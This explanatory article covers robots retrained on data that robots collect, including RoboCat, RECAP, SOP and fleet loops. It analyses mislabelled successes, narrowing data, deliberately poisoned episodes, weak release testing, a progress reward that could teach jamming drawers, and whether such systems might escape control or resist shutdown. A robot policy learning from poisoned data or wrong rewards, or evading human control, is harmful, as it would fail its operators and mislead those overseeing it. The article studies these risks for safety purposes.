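# Ordinary failure risks of robots that are retrained on data robots collect

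## How does a robot come to be trained on data that robots collected?

Robot learning is the part of robotics in which robots get their behaviour from recorded examples and trial and error, instead of from hand-written rules as older robots did. The learned program that turns what a robot senses into movements is called a policy. Engineers train most policies on recordings that people made while steering a robot. For some policies, they also use recordings that robots made alone, while practising or doing paid work, to train the next version. RoboCat, which DeepMind presented in 2023, is the best-known case, and larger retraining loops have followed. Engineers call the loop a data flywheel when the data comes from working robots. Deployed robots produce data, engineers use it to train a better policy, and the robots produce more data while running that policy.

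These loops can fail in ordinary ways, each starting at a specific point in the loop. Mistaken success labels can multiply, the data can narrow to a few familiar situations, bad recordings can get into a shared pool, and a policy that has become worse can reach the robots because nobody tested it properly.

### Episodes and two ways of learning from them

An episode, also called a rollout or trajectory, is one attempt at a task, recorded from start to end. For a robot that opens drawers, an episode might contain twenty seconds of camera images, joint positions and motor commands. A demonstration is an episode in which a person steers the robot, usually by remote control (teleoperation). Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the top drawer", and output robot actions.

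Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the actions in recorded episodes. Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ so that the recorded action $a$ becomes more probable, given the observation $o$ at that moment and the instruction $\ell$:

$$\max_\theta \; \sum_i y_i \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t}, \ell_i)$$

Here $i$ runs over episodes and $t$ over time steps. In plain behaviour cloning every $y_i$ equals 1, so the formula does not depend on whether the drawer opened. That does little harm when the demonstrations are good, but a robot trained this way on its own attempts would learn to copy its failures too. Engineers therefore set $y_i$ to 1 for episodes judged successful and to 0 for the rest. This method is called filtered behaviour cloning, and it depends on accurate labels.

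A well-known weakness of copying is that a demonstrator's recordings cover the states a competent person reaches, while the robot's own small errors carry it into other states, where it errs more. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) sets out the classic result, which Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the demonstrator's states, its shortfall relative to the demonstrator over a task of $T$ steps can grow as $T^2\epsilon$, so doubling the task's length can quadruple the shortfall. A year later, Ross and colleagues showed that their method, DAgger, reduces this growth to roughly $T\epsilon$ by having an expert label the states the policy itself visits, as long as an expert could recover from any single wrong action with limited loss of performance. The robot's own episodes are therefore useful because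 they include states missing from the demonstrations. But DAgger's guarantee assumes that an expert supplies the right action, so it does not extend to a robot that merely copies its own successes.

In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training shifts it towards actions that raise the expected total, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy trained this way can outperform its demonstrator, for instance in speed, but one that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a 2017 attempt to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. The researchers failed when they rewarded only the finished job, but succeeded after 50 hours of training when they also rewarded intermediate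 steps, and 25 human demonstrations cut that to about six hours. Reinforcement learning therefore works best when demonstrations have already made the policy partly competent.

### Why anyone would want self-collected data

The biggest AI models learn from tens of trillions of tokens (word fragments), according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026). Robots have no comparable stock of data. The largest open dataset of robots performing tasks, ABC-130K, holds 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI. The Shanghai team cite a 2025 estimate by the roboticist Ken Goldberg that the largest teleoperation datasets amounted to about one year of robot experience, while a person would need some 100,000 years to read and view what a vision-language model trains on. The company Generalist AI has since claimed a private collection of more than 270,000 hours of manipulation data, in a 2025 blog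 post that has not been peer reviewed. That is about 31 years of data, and Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years is still more than 3,000 times as large.

Robot data is scarce mostly because collecting it takes so much labour. Fifty collectors at 13 institutions spent a year gathering the 350 hours in DROID, a widely used open dataset. Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) describes a training centre in Wuhan where 70 trainers on eight-hour shifts operate 46 robots and produce about 100 usable hours of data a day. If all 70 work every day, each usable hour takes more than five hours of trainers' time, not counting the staff who annotate the video.

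There are cheaper substitutes for robot data, but they have limitations. Video of people working doesn't record robot commands or forces. Simulation has worked well for walking but much less well for handling objects, because friction and contact are hard to simulate accurately. Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised a large simulation project at the Allen Institute for AI, told the newsletter Understanding AI that enough variety in simulation could close the gap, and Deepak Pathak of the start-up Skild holds a similar view. Most of the experts its reporter interviewed were less hopeful, and the Allen Institute project was limited to rigid and hinged objects.

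A robot that records its own attempts in the real world automatically collects data with accurate physics, and it needs no operator for most of its hours. This saves only some of the labour. Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), whose study the Shanghai team summarise, found that preparing the workspace, resetting objects and detecting success still took a lot of work. They also found that on some tasks a few extra demonstrations helped more than many autonomous episodes. Pathak also points to a chicken-and-egg problem for flywheels, because a robot must already be useful before anyone will let it gather data at work.

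### One round in five steps

A round is one pass through the loop: collect, label and select, retrain, test, deploy. The Shanghai team write it as four functions, here with slightly lighter notation:

$$\begin{aligned}
B_k &= \text{Collect}(\pi_k, A_k) \\
D_{k+1} &= D_k \cup \text{Curate}(B_k) \\
(\tilde{\pi}, W_{k+1}) &= \text{TrainAndCalibrate}(D_{k+1}, W_k) \\
\pi_{k+1} &= \text{Accept}(\tilde{\pi}, \pi_k; E)
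\end{aligned}$$

The index $k$ counts rounds. $\pi_k$ is the current policy, $A_k$ the plan for what to collect, $B_k$ the new batch of episodes and $D_k$ the training data so far. $W_k$ is a simulator, or a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions. $\tilde{\pi}$ is the candidate policy, and $E$ is a set of test conditions not used in training. Deployment is the point at which $\pi_{k+1}$ goes onto the robot and the next Collect begins, and it has no function of its own.

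One invented example, which the Shanghai team also uses, is a robot that opens drawers in office kitchens. It opens most drawers, but at one site its pulls stall because the drawers have a soft-close damper and a catch.

**Collect.** The robot tries to open drawers using policy $\pi_k$ and records each attempt. The plan $A_k$ determines which drawers it visits and which recordings it uploads. It might upload every pull with an unusual force profile, every attempt in which a person took over, and a sample of the routine successes. Somebody must define success beforehand, for instance as moving the drawer front 20 centimetres. Each recording must also include the policy version, the reason the attempt ended and any human help, because an emergency stop and a failed pull can look very similar in a log.

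Curation means labelling what each recording shows and selecting which recordings to train on. The label can come from a person, a sensor rule or a success detector, which is a model that judges from a recording whether the robot did the task. A success detector is a reward model, a model that scores episodes, whose only scores are yes and no. A false positive is a failure labelled as a success, such as a stalled pull labelled as an opened drawer, and a false negative is a success labelled as a failure. Raw accuracy can mislead. If 80 of 100 pulls work, a detector that always answers "success" is right 80 per cent of the time but catches no failures. Balanced accuracy averages the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly, which gives that detector (1.00 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.50, the same as guessing.

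The Shanghai team advise recording separately whether the recording is sound, whether the robot succeeded and whether its actions are fit to copy. A recording of a stalled pull can be sound and useful for training a success detector, even though the pull should not be imitated. If an operator then takes over and works the drawer free, that part of the recording becomes a demonstration of recovery, credited to the operator. *RoboLineage* (2026), which describes a set of software agents that manage data across policy versions, adds a check on the whole collection, because episodes that are good individually may still include almost no data on some phase of the task. The system freezes the chosen set before training and links the new policy to that set and to its parent policy, so engineers can later trace what a policy learned from.

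Because the second line takes a union, the pool only grows. An episode that Curate wrongly accepts in round 3 will be used to train every later policy until somebody removes it.

**Retrain.** TrainAndCalibrate trains the candidate $\tilde{\pi}$ on the enlarged pool, by behaviour cloning, reinforcement learning or a mixture of the two. If the loop has a simulator $W$, this step also calibrates it. The simulated drawer had no damper, so simulated pulls succeeded where real ones stalled, and engineers use force measurements from the site to correct the simulation. Teams also have to choose which model to start training from. *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (Grannen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) returns to the original pretrained model in every round and fine-tunes it on all the data gathered so far. Teams can instead continue from the latest version, but the new training may overwrite old skills.

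**Test.** Accept compares the candidate with the frozen $\pi_k$ on drawers outside the training data, at the troublesome site and elsewhere, and keeps the candidate only if it does better. The robot has to perform the task in these trials, not just predict recorded actions. In a study by Mandlekar and colleagues (2022), the version that best predicted the actions in held-out recordings did significantly worse at the task than the version with the most successful trials. A release gate is a test that a retrained policy must pass before it replaces the old one. It guards against regression, a loss of ability on some task or condition between one version and the next. The gate becomes less reliable with use because repeated decisions on the same $E$ gradually fit the policy to it, so the Shanghai team want the set refreshed from time to time. Some loops have no gate. The published algorithm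 of Grannen and colleagues, for example, goes straight from fine-tuning to the next deployment.

**Deploy.** Engineers put the accepted policy on the robot and keep the old version in case they need to go back. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey with the same short title, distinguishes releasing new weights from activating them on a robot, which allows a staged start. Once the new policy is running, the robot gets through drawers that used to stop it, so its next batch of recordings is different.

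### Three settings for the same loop

In autonomous practice, robots attempt tasks without a person steering them, in order to collect training data. In a laboratory, the drawer robot might open and shut the same four cabinets all night. Researchers control the scene, and a failed pull does little harm. Early projects tended to focus on grasping, because a robot can check whether its gripper holds anything. Levine and colleagues (2018) gathered more than 800,000 grasp attempts on up to 14 robots. If a camera freezes or a reset fails while no one is watching, a whole night's episodes can be worthless.

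Robots can also collect data while doing useful work, though most of what they encounter is then routine. Grannen and colleagues sent a mobile robot arm, Scanford, through the East Asia Library for two weeks to photograph 2,103 shelves. A vision-language model read the titles and call numbers, and software compared each reading with the library catalogue and discarded poor matches. Retraining on the remaining data raised the share of books the model identified from 32.0 to 71.8 per cent, and the scanning saved an estimated 18.7 hours of staff time. Scanford is a clear example of the loop, but a limited guide to robots that handle objects. The retraining improved the model that reads the spines and did not change how the arm moves. The catalogue also provided an unusually good outside check on the labels, whereas a kitchen has no comparable record of what is in its drawers.

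In a fleet, many robots share one policy and one data pool. If one robot encounters a sticky drawer, that experience can become training data for all of them. Fleets may practise or do paid work, so this arrangement overlaps with the other two. The pool also mixes data from machines that differ in wear, calibration and repair history, and the Shanghai team warn that pooling can hide such differences.

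### Batches and continuous updates

In the four-line notation, $\pi_k$ stays frozen while it collects $B_k$, and training happens afterwards. RECAP, a reinforcement-learning method from the American company Physical Intelligence (unrelated to the Shanghai team), follows this pattern. It gathers a batch of robot attempts and human corrections, updates the policy offline and then tries the updated policy on the robot. In continuous learning, collection and training can overlap. For example, SOP, a 2026 system from Pan and colleagues, streams episodes and human corrections from a fleet to a central learner as they occur.

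Continuous updating shortens the wait between a failure and its correction, but it makes testing harder. Batch retraining has a natural pause for the Accept step, and every episode in a batch comes from one known version of the policy. With continuous updating, the policy running in the afternoon may differ from the one that passed a test that morning.

Both kinds of updating differ from ordinary feedback, which Gao and colleagues distinguish from training. When a robot senses that a drawer is stuck and pulls harder, it changes its next action but not its parameters.

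### Where the four risks enter

Labelling errors enter at Curate, where a stalled pull wrongly labelled a success joins the pool as an example to copy. Coverage is the range of starting states, objects, places and ways of acting in the training data. It can narrow at Collect, because $\pi_k$ records only the situations it reaches. Corrupted episodes enter at the union sign, where new recordings join the shared pool, as do episodes that somebody has deliberately altered to make the trained policy misbehave (data poisoning). Inadequate testing is a fault in Accept, which can pass a candidate that opens the new drawers but no longer reliably opens the old ones.

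## What did RoboCat do, and in what sense did it improve itself?

RoboCat is a policy for robot arms that Google DeepMind announced in June 2023. *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a generalist, a single neural network that performs many tasks on several kinds of arm. It had 1.18 billion parameters, and its tasks included stacking blocks, lifting fruit and fitting gears onto pegs. Robots had collected their own training data before RoboCat. In the QT-Opt study of 2018, researchers used more than 580,000 grasp attempts to train a policy that picked up unfamiliar objects 96 per cent of the time, according to the Shanghai team's *Physical AI*. That policy learned only grasping, whereas DeepMind's researchers set specialised copies of RoboCat to practise eleven tasks, then trained one network on the recordings and all their other data.

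RoboCat's arms worked in a laboratory, each inside a standard cage over a basket with a base 25 centimetres square. On the real arms, the finished generalist's success rates ranged from 97 per cent for taking gears off pegs to 17 per cent for building an inverted pyramid. RoboCat is old by 2026 standards, but its published episode counts and test results are detailed enough for a reader to check what the practice contributed.

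### Goal images and hindsight relabelling

Many newer policies take a written instruction. RoboCat took a picture of the finished job. At each time step $t$ it chose an action $a_t$ given an observation $o_t$ (camera images and joint readings) and a goal image $g_t$:

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_t, g_t)$$

The goal image shows one example of the completed task. For "insert the apple into the bowl", any picture of an apple in the bowl will do, and the robot does not have to reproduce the apple's exact position. The team used only tasks whose success can be judged from the final state, which excludes tasks such as stirring a pot for a full minute.

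Goal images allow hindsight relabelling, in which engineers use the last image of an episode as that episode's goal. Suppose the robot tries to put an apple in a bowl and drops it beside the bowl. The episode fails at the original task, but it is a correct example of how to reach a goal image that shows an apple lying beside a bowl, so the policy can copy it. Nobody has to judge first whether the episode succeeded. RoboCat could therefore learn from its failures, which filtered behaviour cloning discards. By default, the team sampled failed and successful episodes of a task equally often when training the generalist.

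Hindsight goals alone would not teach the policy that many different pictures show the same task. For half of the training on successful episodes, the team therefore replaced the goal image with the last image of a different success at the same task. This swap depends on correct success labels. If a detector mistakes the dropped apple for a success, training may pair those actions with a picture of an apple in the bowl, which teaches the policy to drop the apple when it should put it in the bowl. Hindsight relabelling therefore limits the harm from false positives to the swapped goals, but does not eliminate it.

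### From demonstrations to a new generalist

For each new task, people first recorded 100 to 1,000 demonstrations by teleoperation. Engineers then fine-tuned the existing generalist on the successful ones, which produced a specialist that was good at the new task but might have lost some of its old skills. The specialist practised the task on real arms, about 10,000 times on average according to Google DeepMind's *RoboCat* (2023), the company's announcement. Finally, the team added the new recordings to the old data and trained a new generalist on the combined set:

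$$D_{\text{next}} = D \cup \bigcup_{y \in Y} \left( D^{y}_{\text{demo}} \cup D^{y}_{\text{imp}} \right)$$

Here $D$ is the existing data, $Y$ is the set of new tasks, $D^{y}_{\text{demo}}$ is the demonstrations of task $y$, and $D^{y}_{\text{imp}}$ is the episodes that the specialist recorded while practising it. Keeping $D$ in the union lets the new generalist relearn what the specialists lost. The formula has nothing that corresponds to the Accept step in the four-line loop. Bousmalis and colleagues tested the new generalist on 141 task variations, but they did not define a rule for rejecting it.

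To practise without an operator, a robot needs a way to tell whether it succeeded and a way to set up the next attempt. For the success check, the team hired crowd workers to watch recordings and mark when a task went from unsolved to solved or back. Software labelled the remaining time steps, so a 1,200-step episode typically needed fewer than five marks. The team then used these labels to train an image classifier for each task. The classifiers were right only about 90 per cent of the time, so people counted the successes by eye for the published results.

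Many tasks end in a state where another can begin, so the researchers handled resets by grouping tasks into what they call policy pools. Once the robot has put a gear on its peg, it can practise taking the gear off, and then putting it on again. With three gears, a pool contains nine tasks: lifting, inserting and removing each one. Before every episode, the success detectors check which tasks are possible, and a scheduler picks one at random. Lifting tasks need no such check, so the robot can run them in any order. With policy pools, the robot spends no time on separate resets, and each task starts from more varied positions than a fixed reset routine would give. For the coloured blocks, the researchers used a scripted routine that found the blocks and moved them to new places.

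### What the practice added

The practice data covered eleven tasks. Eight involved lifting a fruit or vegetable, and three involved building with blocks. The counts in the paper add up to about 112,000 practice episodes, a third of which succeeded. These made up less than 3 per cent of the roughly four million episodes listed for the final generalist, most of which came from simulation.

To test whether these episodes helped, Bousmalis and colleagues trained two smaller models of 364 million parameters each. Both learned from the same block-building data and from 500 demonstrations of each of four other tasks: lifting an apple, lifting a banana, lifting a peach, and stacking a blue block on a green one. One model also trained on the practice episodes for those tasks, and it did better on all four. The comparison separates the effect of the practice data from that of the demonstrations, and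 it is the paper's best evidence that the loop worked.

The team trained each model only once, because repeating the training and the robot tests would have cost too much, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. The specialist policies that collected the data were derived from models like RoboCat-lim, an earlier version with 1.18 billion parameters. The small model was therefore probably learning from practice data collected by policies about three times its size, which is less like self-improvement than it first appears. The experiment also did not compare practice with an equal effort spent on collecting more demonstrations. When Mirchandani and colleagues made that comparison, demonstrations helped more than practice on some tasks.

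At full scale, the team compared the final generalist with the agents that had generated its data, and reported that it was about as good or better in most cases. The table below gives a rough version of the same comparison, based on the published counts. It covers the ten practised tasks for which the paper gives both a success rate during collection and a final score.

| Task | Successful human demonstrations | Practice episodes | Success during practice | Final generalist |
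|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift apple | 1,956 | 14,175 | 57% | 40% |
| Lift banana | 2,320 | 10,908 | 42% | 59% |
| Lift peach | 2,200 | 13,534 | 18% | 57% |
| Lift carrot | 2,819 | 9,633 | 33% | 50% |
| Lift cucumber | 3,162 | 9,728 | 42% | 50% |
| Lift pepper | 1,938 | 9,339 | 24% | 49% |
| Lift potato | 2,553 | 9,870 | 28% | 67% |
| Stack blue on green | 424 | 8,012 | 52% | 45% |
| Build tower | 926 | 12,494 | 38% | 23% |
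| Build inverted pyramid | 1,409 | 12,236 | 9% | 17% |

The generalist beat the collection rate on seven tasks and fell short on three. Small gaps mean little, because each final score comes from around 100 trials and the collection figures probably come from automatic labels. The gains on the peach and the potato are too large to explain that way.

But those gains could have causes other than practice. The team had fine-tuned each specialist on 500 or 1,000 successful demonstrations, whereas the final generalist learned from every demonstration that people recorded for the task, often two or three thousand. It also learned from many other tasks. The two tasks with the fewest demonstrations, stacking blue on green and building a tower, are both among the three on which the generalist did worse than the specialists that collected its data. Ten tasks are too few to be conclusive, but we would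 expect this pattern if the extra human data accounted for part of the improvement.

A generalist could also do much worse than a good specialist. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, RoboCat-lim succeeded 88 per cent of the time. The final generalist succeeded 45 per cent of the time on the same task, even though its training data included thousands of practice episodes of it.

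Bousmalis and colleagues claim only that their experiments demonstrate "one successful iteration" of the process. They did not use the final generalist to collect data and then train a successor on that data. The experiments therefore don't show whether the gains would have continued, levelled off or reversed, and they provide no evidence about errors that take several rounds to build up.

The results may also depend on details of the laboratory. *Takeaways from DeepMind's RoboCat Paper*, a 2023 commentary by a roboticist at the company 1X, praises the work's rigour but predicts that even a bin of a different size would have changed the results. The RoboCat paper gives an example of this sensitivity, in which a smaller model inserted gears 38 per cent of the time when the peg board could slide and 64 per cent when researchers fixed it in place. The commentary focuses on how well skills transfer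 between tasks and robots, and does not discuss self-improvement.

### The rise from 36 to 74 per cent

In RoboCat's best-known result, from DeepMind's announcement, the initial version succeeded on previously unseen tasks 36 per cent of the time and the final version 74 per cent, each after 500 demonstrations per task. The chart of these results appears under the heading "The self-improving generalist", so a reader could easily conclude that practice had doubled the robot's success rate.

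Google DeepMind says the initial version had one round of training, while the final one had "extensive and diverse training, including self-improvement", so the figure does not measure the effect of self-improvement alone. It attributes the difference to a greater diversity of tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, gave the same explanation, noting that the final version had trained on significantly more tasks.

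The paper shows what those extra tasks probably were. It compares RoboCat-lim with the final generalist on putting fruit into a bowl and taking it out again, after fine-tuning both on the same number of demonstrations. With 500 demonstrations, the final version scored 84 per cent on insertion and 64 per cent on removal. These average 74 per cent, so this is very likely the comparison in DeepMind's chart. RoboCat-lim had learned only to stack blocks and gears and build towers and pyramids, mostly in simulation. The final version had also learned from simulated building tasks that the team had withheld from RoboCat-lim, from the demonstrations and practice episodes for the eleven tasks, and from a set of gear-handling demonstrations. People had recorded about 644,000 successful gear-handling episodes by teleoperation, mostly in simulation, which is more than five times the number of practice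 episodes.

Practice may well have contributed. The researchers suggest that lifting fruit and vegetables made the bowl tasks easier to learn, and the robots had recorded most of the lifting episodes themselves. But to measure that contribution, the team would have had to train the full-size generalist again without the practice data, and the paper reports no such run. The experiment with the smaller models did isolate practice data, but it tested different tasks and did not produce the 36 or the 74 per cent. Neither version in the chart had practised the bowl tasks. The chart shows how well they learned new tasks from human demonstrations, and the version with broader training learned them better.

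### Who was doing the improving?

Bousmalis and colleagues use "self-improvement" narrowly, to mean that a fine-tuned version of the agent generates training data for the next version. RoboCat clearly did that, but every new task began with human demonstrations. More than 100 teleoperators in four countries recorded over 4,000 hours of them across the project, and crowd workers supplied the labels for the success detectors. The phrase can be read more strongly, and some press coverage read it that way. The Independent's *Google’s DeepMind unveils AI robot that can teach itself without supervision* wrongly reported that the agent could teach itself new tasks with no human supervision.

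DeepMind described RoboCat's self-improvement more cautiously in the paper than in the announcement, which mentions an "ability to independently learn skills and rapidly self-improve". The paper's broader-impact statement discusses the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, because RoboCat's loop of data collection and retraining partly resembles reinforcement learning. It cites earlier work by Omohundro and by Turner and colleagues, who argued that goal-directed systems may tend to seek resources or power. According to the statement, RoboCat differs from a system that learns as it acts because people start and stop the data collection, frozen versions of the policy control the robot, and training happens separately on a fixed dataset. The statement describes RoboCat's self-improvement capabilities as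 "not autonomous".

The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, September 2026) sets a stricter test for a related term, self-evolution. It counts an update to a robot as self-evolution only if the update is experience-driven, persistent and autonomous. An experience-driven update draws on the robot's own episodes, on data it generated or on human feedback, and addresses a particular lack of ability. A persistent update changes the robot lastingly, rather than only altering its behaviour for the moment. For an update to be autonomous, the robot must have some mechanism for starting exploration, reflection or reconfiguration itself.

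RoboCat meets the experience requirement, since its practice episodes trained the next version to do tasks that the earlier one could not. It also meets the persistence requirement, because the training produced new weights. It falls short on autonomy. The scheduler picked each task at random from a list that people had written, and the robots could practise only tasks for which people had provided demonstrations and goal images. People also decided how the learning worked, for example by halving the weight of simulated data after a million training steps.

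The survey by Nguyen and colleagues also includes a weaker, passive form of self-evolution, which starts only when someone outside provides the data and control, whereas the robot itself initiates the active form. RoboCat fits the passive description well. But it is hard to see how a passive system could meet the definition's requirement of autonomy, so whether RoboCat counts as self-evolving depends on which part of the definition one applies. The definition was also meant for robots already in use, and DeepMind had not deployed RoboCat outside research.

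A more informative description would list who does each job. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) has a table that does this for the loops it reviews. At deployment, for example, people give approval and handle the physical setup, while the system carries out an approved release or rollback. A similar table for RoboCat would show robots generating episodes, detectors sorting them, and people doing nearly everything else.

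### Does the wording matter for safety?

Loose use of "self-improving" arguably does harm by drawing safety effort to the wrong place. The term suggests a machine that redesigns itself and escapes control, so people who worry about that will ask whether the robot can start its own training, resist shutdown or acquire its own goals. For RoboCat, the answers are reassuring, which may lead a reader to conclude wrongly that the loop is safe. A robot running a frozen policy can still fail a grasp that a detector labels as a success. A fixed training dataset can still contain errors, and a person who can stop the collection may not know that last week's data made the new version worse. Finding these faults takes label audits, data checks and tests on old tasks.

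The broader-impact statement partly supports this. Besides AGI safety, it covers misplaced trust in human-like machines and the danger of abrupt movements when skills transfer from one robot to another. It does not discuss wrong success labels or a retrained version that loses old skills. The paper does list the quality of the data-collecting policy among the factors that may affect performance, and it says that nobody has evaluated RoboCat for safe use outside research. It therefore mentions some ordinary problems but does not connect them to the self-improvement loop.

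The argument is weaker as a claim about the whole field. It assumes that attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other, but neither the RoboCat paper nor the later surveys measure such a trade-off. Some precautions also help with both kinds of risk. For example, an engineer who freezes each version and records its training data can use those records to investigate a strange new behaviour or a bad batch of labels.

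The main objection is that the term "self-improving" is becoming more accurate. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes MEDAL++, a 2023 system that learns both to perform a task and to undo it, so that it can practise with very little supervision. *Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* (2025) presents a video model that repeatedly updates itself on its own episodes, and reports that the method works without expert-quality demonstrations or success signals from people. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) describes a cycle in which each round should need less outside effort than the last. By October 2026, researchers were using the term "recursive self-improvement" for robots in survey titles. Nguyen and colleagues add that the checking of updates is gradually moving from people to world models (learned simulators).

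This objection holds against anyone who treats RoboCat's limits as permanent. The reassurance depends on how one laboratory organised its work in 2023, and other teams have organised theirs differently. In SOP, for example, training runs while robots are still collecting data. Questions about control that seemed far-fetched for RoboCat will deserve more attention as people automate more of the cycle of collecting data and retraining.

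This is not a reason to give data and testing less attention. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey that deals mainly with software, concludes that a loop can improve only as far as its method of checking results allows, and that "the loop transmits bias as efficiently as capability". It adds that checking is expensive, noisy and slow when the loop involves physical robots. RoboCat's detectors were wrong about one time in ten, but people made up for this by counting the final successes themselves. A team that removes those people to make its loop more autonomous will also lose the check that kept the detectors' mistakes out of the published scores.

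## How well have later practice loops and fleet loops worked?

The best loops since RoboCat have worked well. In the largest, which used up to 96 robots, the average failure rate over five tasks fell from 19 per cent to under 3. But people chose those tasks, reset the scenes and judged every attempt, and the robots had already learned most of their skill from people. Other projects have had less success. In a simulated test with an arm that moves a chess king, retraining on the policy's own episodes made no measurable difference.

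### Loops in which a model picks the task or judges the result

People chose RoboCat's tasks, but two projects in 2024 used AI models to choose tasks. In Google DeepMind's AutoRT, a vision-language model described what a robot could see and a language model suggested things to do there, while people supervised the robots. AutoRT was mainly a way to gather varied data. *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills* (2024), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, presented SOAR, a full loop in which a vision-language model suggested the tasks and judged the attempts, and the team retrained the policy on the episodes.

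Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, did without a separate judge. They first trained a model on demonstrations to do two things: copy the actions, and predict how many steps remain until the task is done. If $d(o_t, \ell)$ is that prediction for observation $o_t$ and instruction $\ell$, the reward for a step is the progress it makes:

$$r_t = d(o_t, \ell) - d(o_{t+1}, \ell)$$

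If the drawer robot's model predicts 40 remaining steps before a movement and 38 after it, the reward is 2. If the pull stalls, the prediction stops falling and the reward drops to zero. The prediction is also used to detect success: an episode counts as a success once the prediction is close enough to zero. A fleet of robots can then practise by reinforcement learning with very little supervision. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that combining this practice with pretraining on web data made it efficient.

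This method saves a lot of labour, but it uses the same prediction for both the reward and success detection. If the model mistakes a jammed drawer for a nearly open one, the reward will teach the robot to jam drawers, and the success detector will probably make the same mistake.

### A robot at work in a library

By contrast, Grannen and colleagues checked their library robot's labels against the catalogue. Of 8,232 labelled images, the software kept 5,019 and discarded the other 39 per cent. On 71 images that people had labelled by hand, retraining raised the model's score from 23 correct (32 per cent) to 51 (72 per cent). The model also got better at reading difficult text in other images, rising from 24.8 to 46.6 per cent on an English set and from 30.8 to 38.0 per cent on a Chinese set.

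Most of the gain came from the first hour and a half of data, about 1,350 images, and the rest added little. The same could happen in other loops, because a robot that keeps working in the same place may soon have little new to record.

People had to step in 26 times over the ten working days, usually because the robot had drifted in the aisle. Twelve of those interventions came on one day, when unusually short shelves probably confused the robot's distance sensor. Each of the 26 interventions took less than five minutes, so together they took at most about two hours, while the robot saved 18.7 hours of scanning.

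### RECAP and its human corrections

Physical Intelligence introduced RECAP in *π*0.6* (2025). The method uses demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and people's corrections. It keeps failed episodes, which filtered behaviour cloning discards, and marks which of their actions were good.

It does so with a value function, a model that estimates from the current observation how well the task is likely to go. The advantage $A$ of an action measures how much better things went after it than the value function had expected. RECAP turns this into a yes-or-no indicator and gives it to the policy as an extra input:

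$$I_t = \mathbf{1}\left[A(o_t, a_t) > \epsilon\right], \qquad \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell, I_t)$$

Engineers train the policy on both kinds of action, each with its indicator. When the robot is working, they set $I_t$ to 1 to get actions of the better kind. In a failed episode, the drawer robot's approach to the handle might still have an indicator of 1, while the stalled pull has 0. A person who then frees the drawer adds an action that the robot might never have produced on its own.

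*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), which also tests a version of RECAP, summarises the original RECAP result as better throughput and robustness on long real-world tasks. Because the original loop includes corrections, that result does not show how much the robot's unaided practice contributed.

### SOP, from one robot to ten

*SOP* (2026) describes a fleet system that can run RECAP continuously instead of in batches. It can instead run a simpler method, HG-DAgger, in which a person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail, providing actions for the policy to copy. The central learner trains on a mixture of new episodes and old demonstrations. The robots fetch the new weights, typically within seconds or tens of seconds, and switch to them only between episodes.

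The SOP team had ten two-armed robots restock groceries, fold laundry and assemble boxes. After three hours with HG-DAgger, the shared policy succeeded 94, 96 and 98 per cent of the time, respectively. RECAP did less well, particularly on groceries. The team suggests that a value function is hard to train for such a variety of objects, whereas a person can show the robot what to do.

The team also measured how long fleets of different sizes took to reach 80 per cent success at restocking:

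| Robots | Minutes to 80% success | Total robot-minutes | Success after three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173.6 | 174 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 126.5 | 253 | 88.7% |
| 4 | 71.7 | 287 | 92.5% |

The SOP team calls this scaling near-linear, which somewhat overstates the result. Four robots were 2.4 times as fast as one, but used about 65 per cent more robot time in total. More robots presumably also meant more human corrections. The team tested scaling on one kind of task with no more than four robots, and says it is an open question whether the pattern holds for much larger fleets.

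Another of their comparisons bears on whether a loop is worth running at all. A weaker starting policy succeeded about 57 per cent of the time. Adding 80 hours of human demonstrations raised that to 61 per cent, while three hours of SOP from the same starting point raised it to 80 per cent. Mirchandani and colleagues sometimes found demonstrations more useful than practice, but the two results may not conflict, because SOP's hours included people correcting the robot when it was failing. The comparison is therefore good evidence for correcting a policy's actual mistakes, but weaker evidence for unattended practice.

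### A fleet of 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) separates the gains from human corrections and from the robots' own practice more clearly. The researchers first trained policies on demonstrations, and these had an average success rate of 36.3 per cent over five tasks. They then used HG-DAgger on several robots at once, and corrections from people raised the average to 81.0 per cent. After that, they stopped collecting human actions and let the robots learn from their own episodes, which raised the average to 97.3 per cent.

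In this last stage, the policy copies only successful episodes, but failures determine which parts it copies most. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end. It then searches the fleet's successful episodes for stretches with similar camera images and joint positions, typically picks the ten closest, and uses them more often in training. For example, if one robot fumbles a charging plug, the policy trains more on recordings of other robots that were in nearly the same position and got the plug in.

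| Task | Robots | Success before this stage | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

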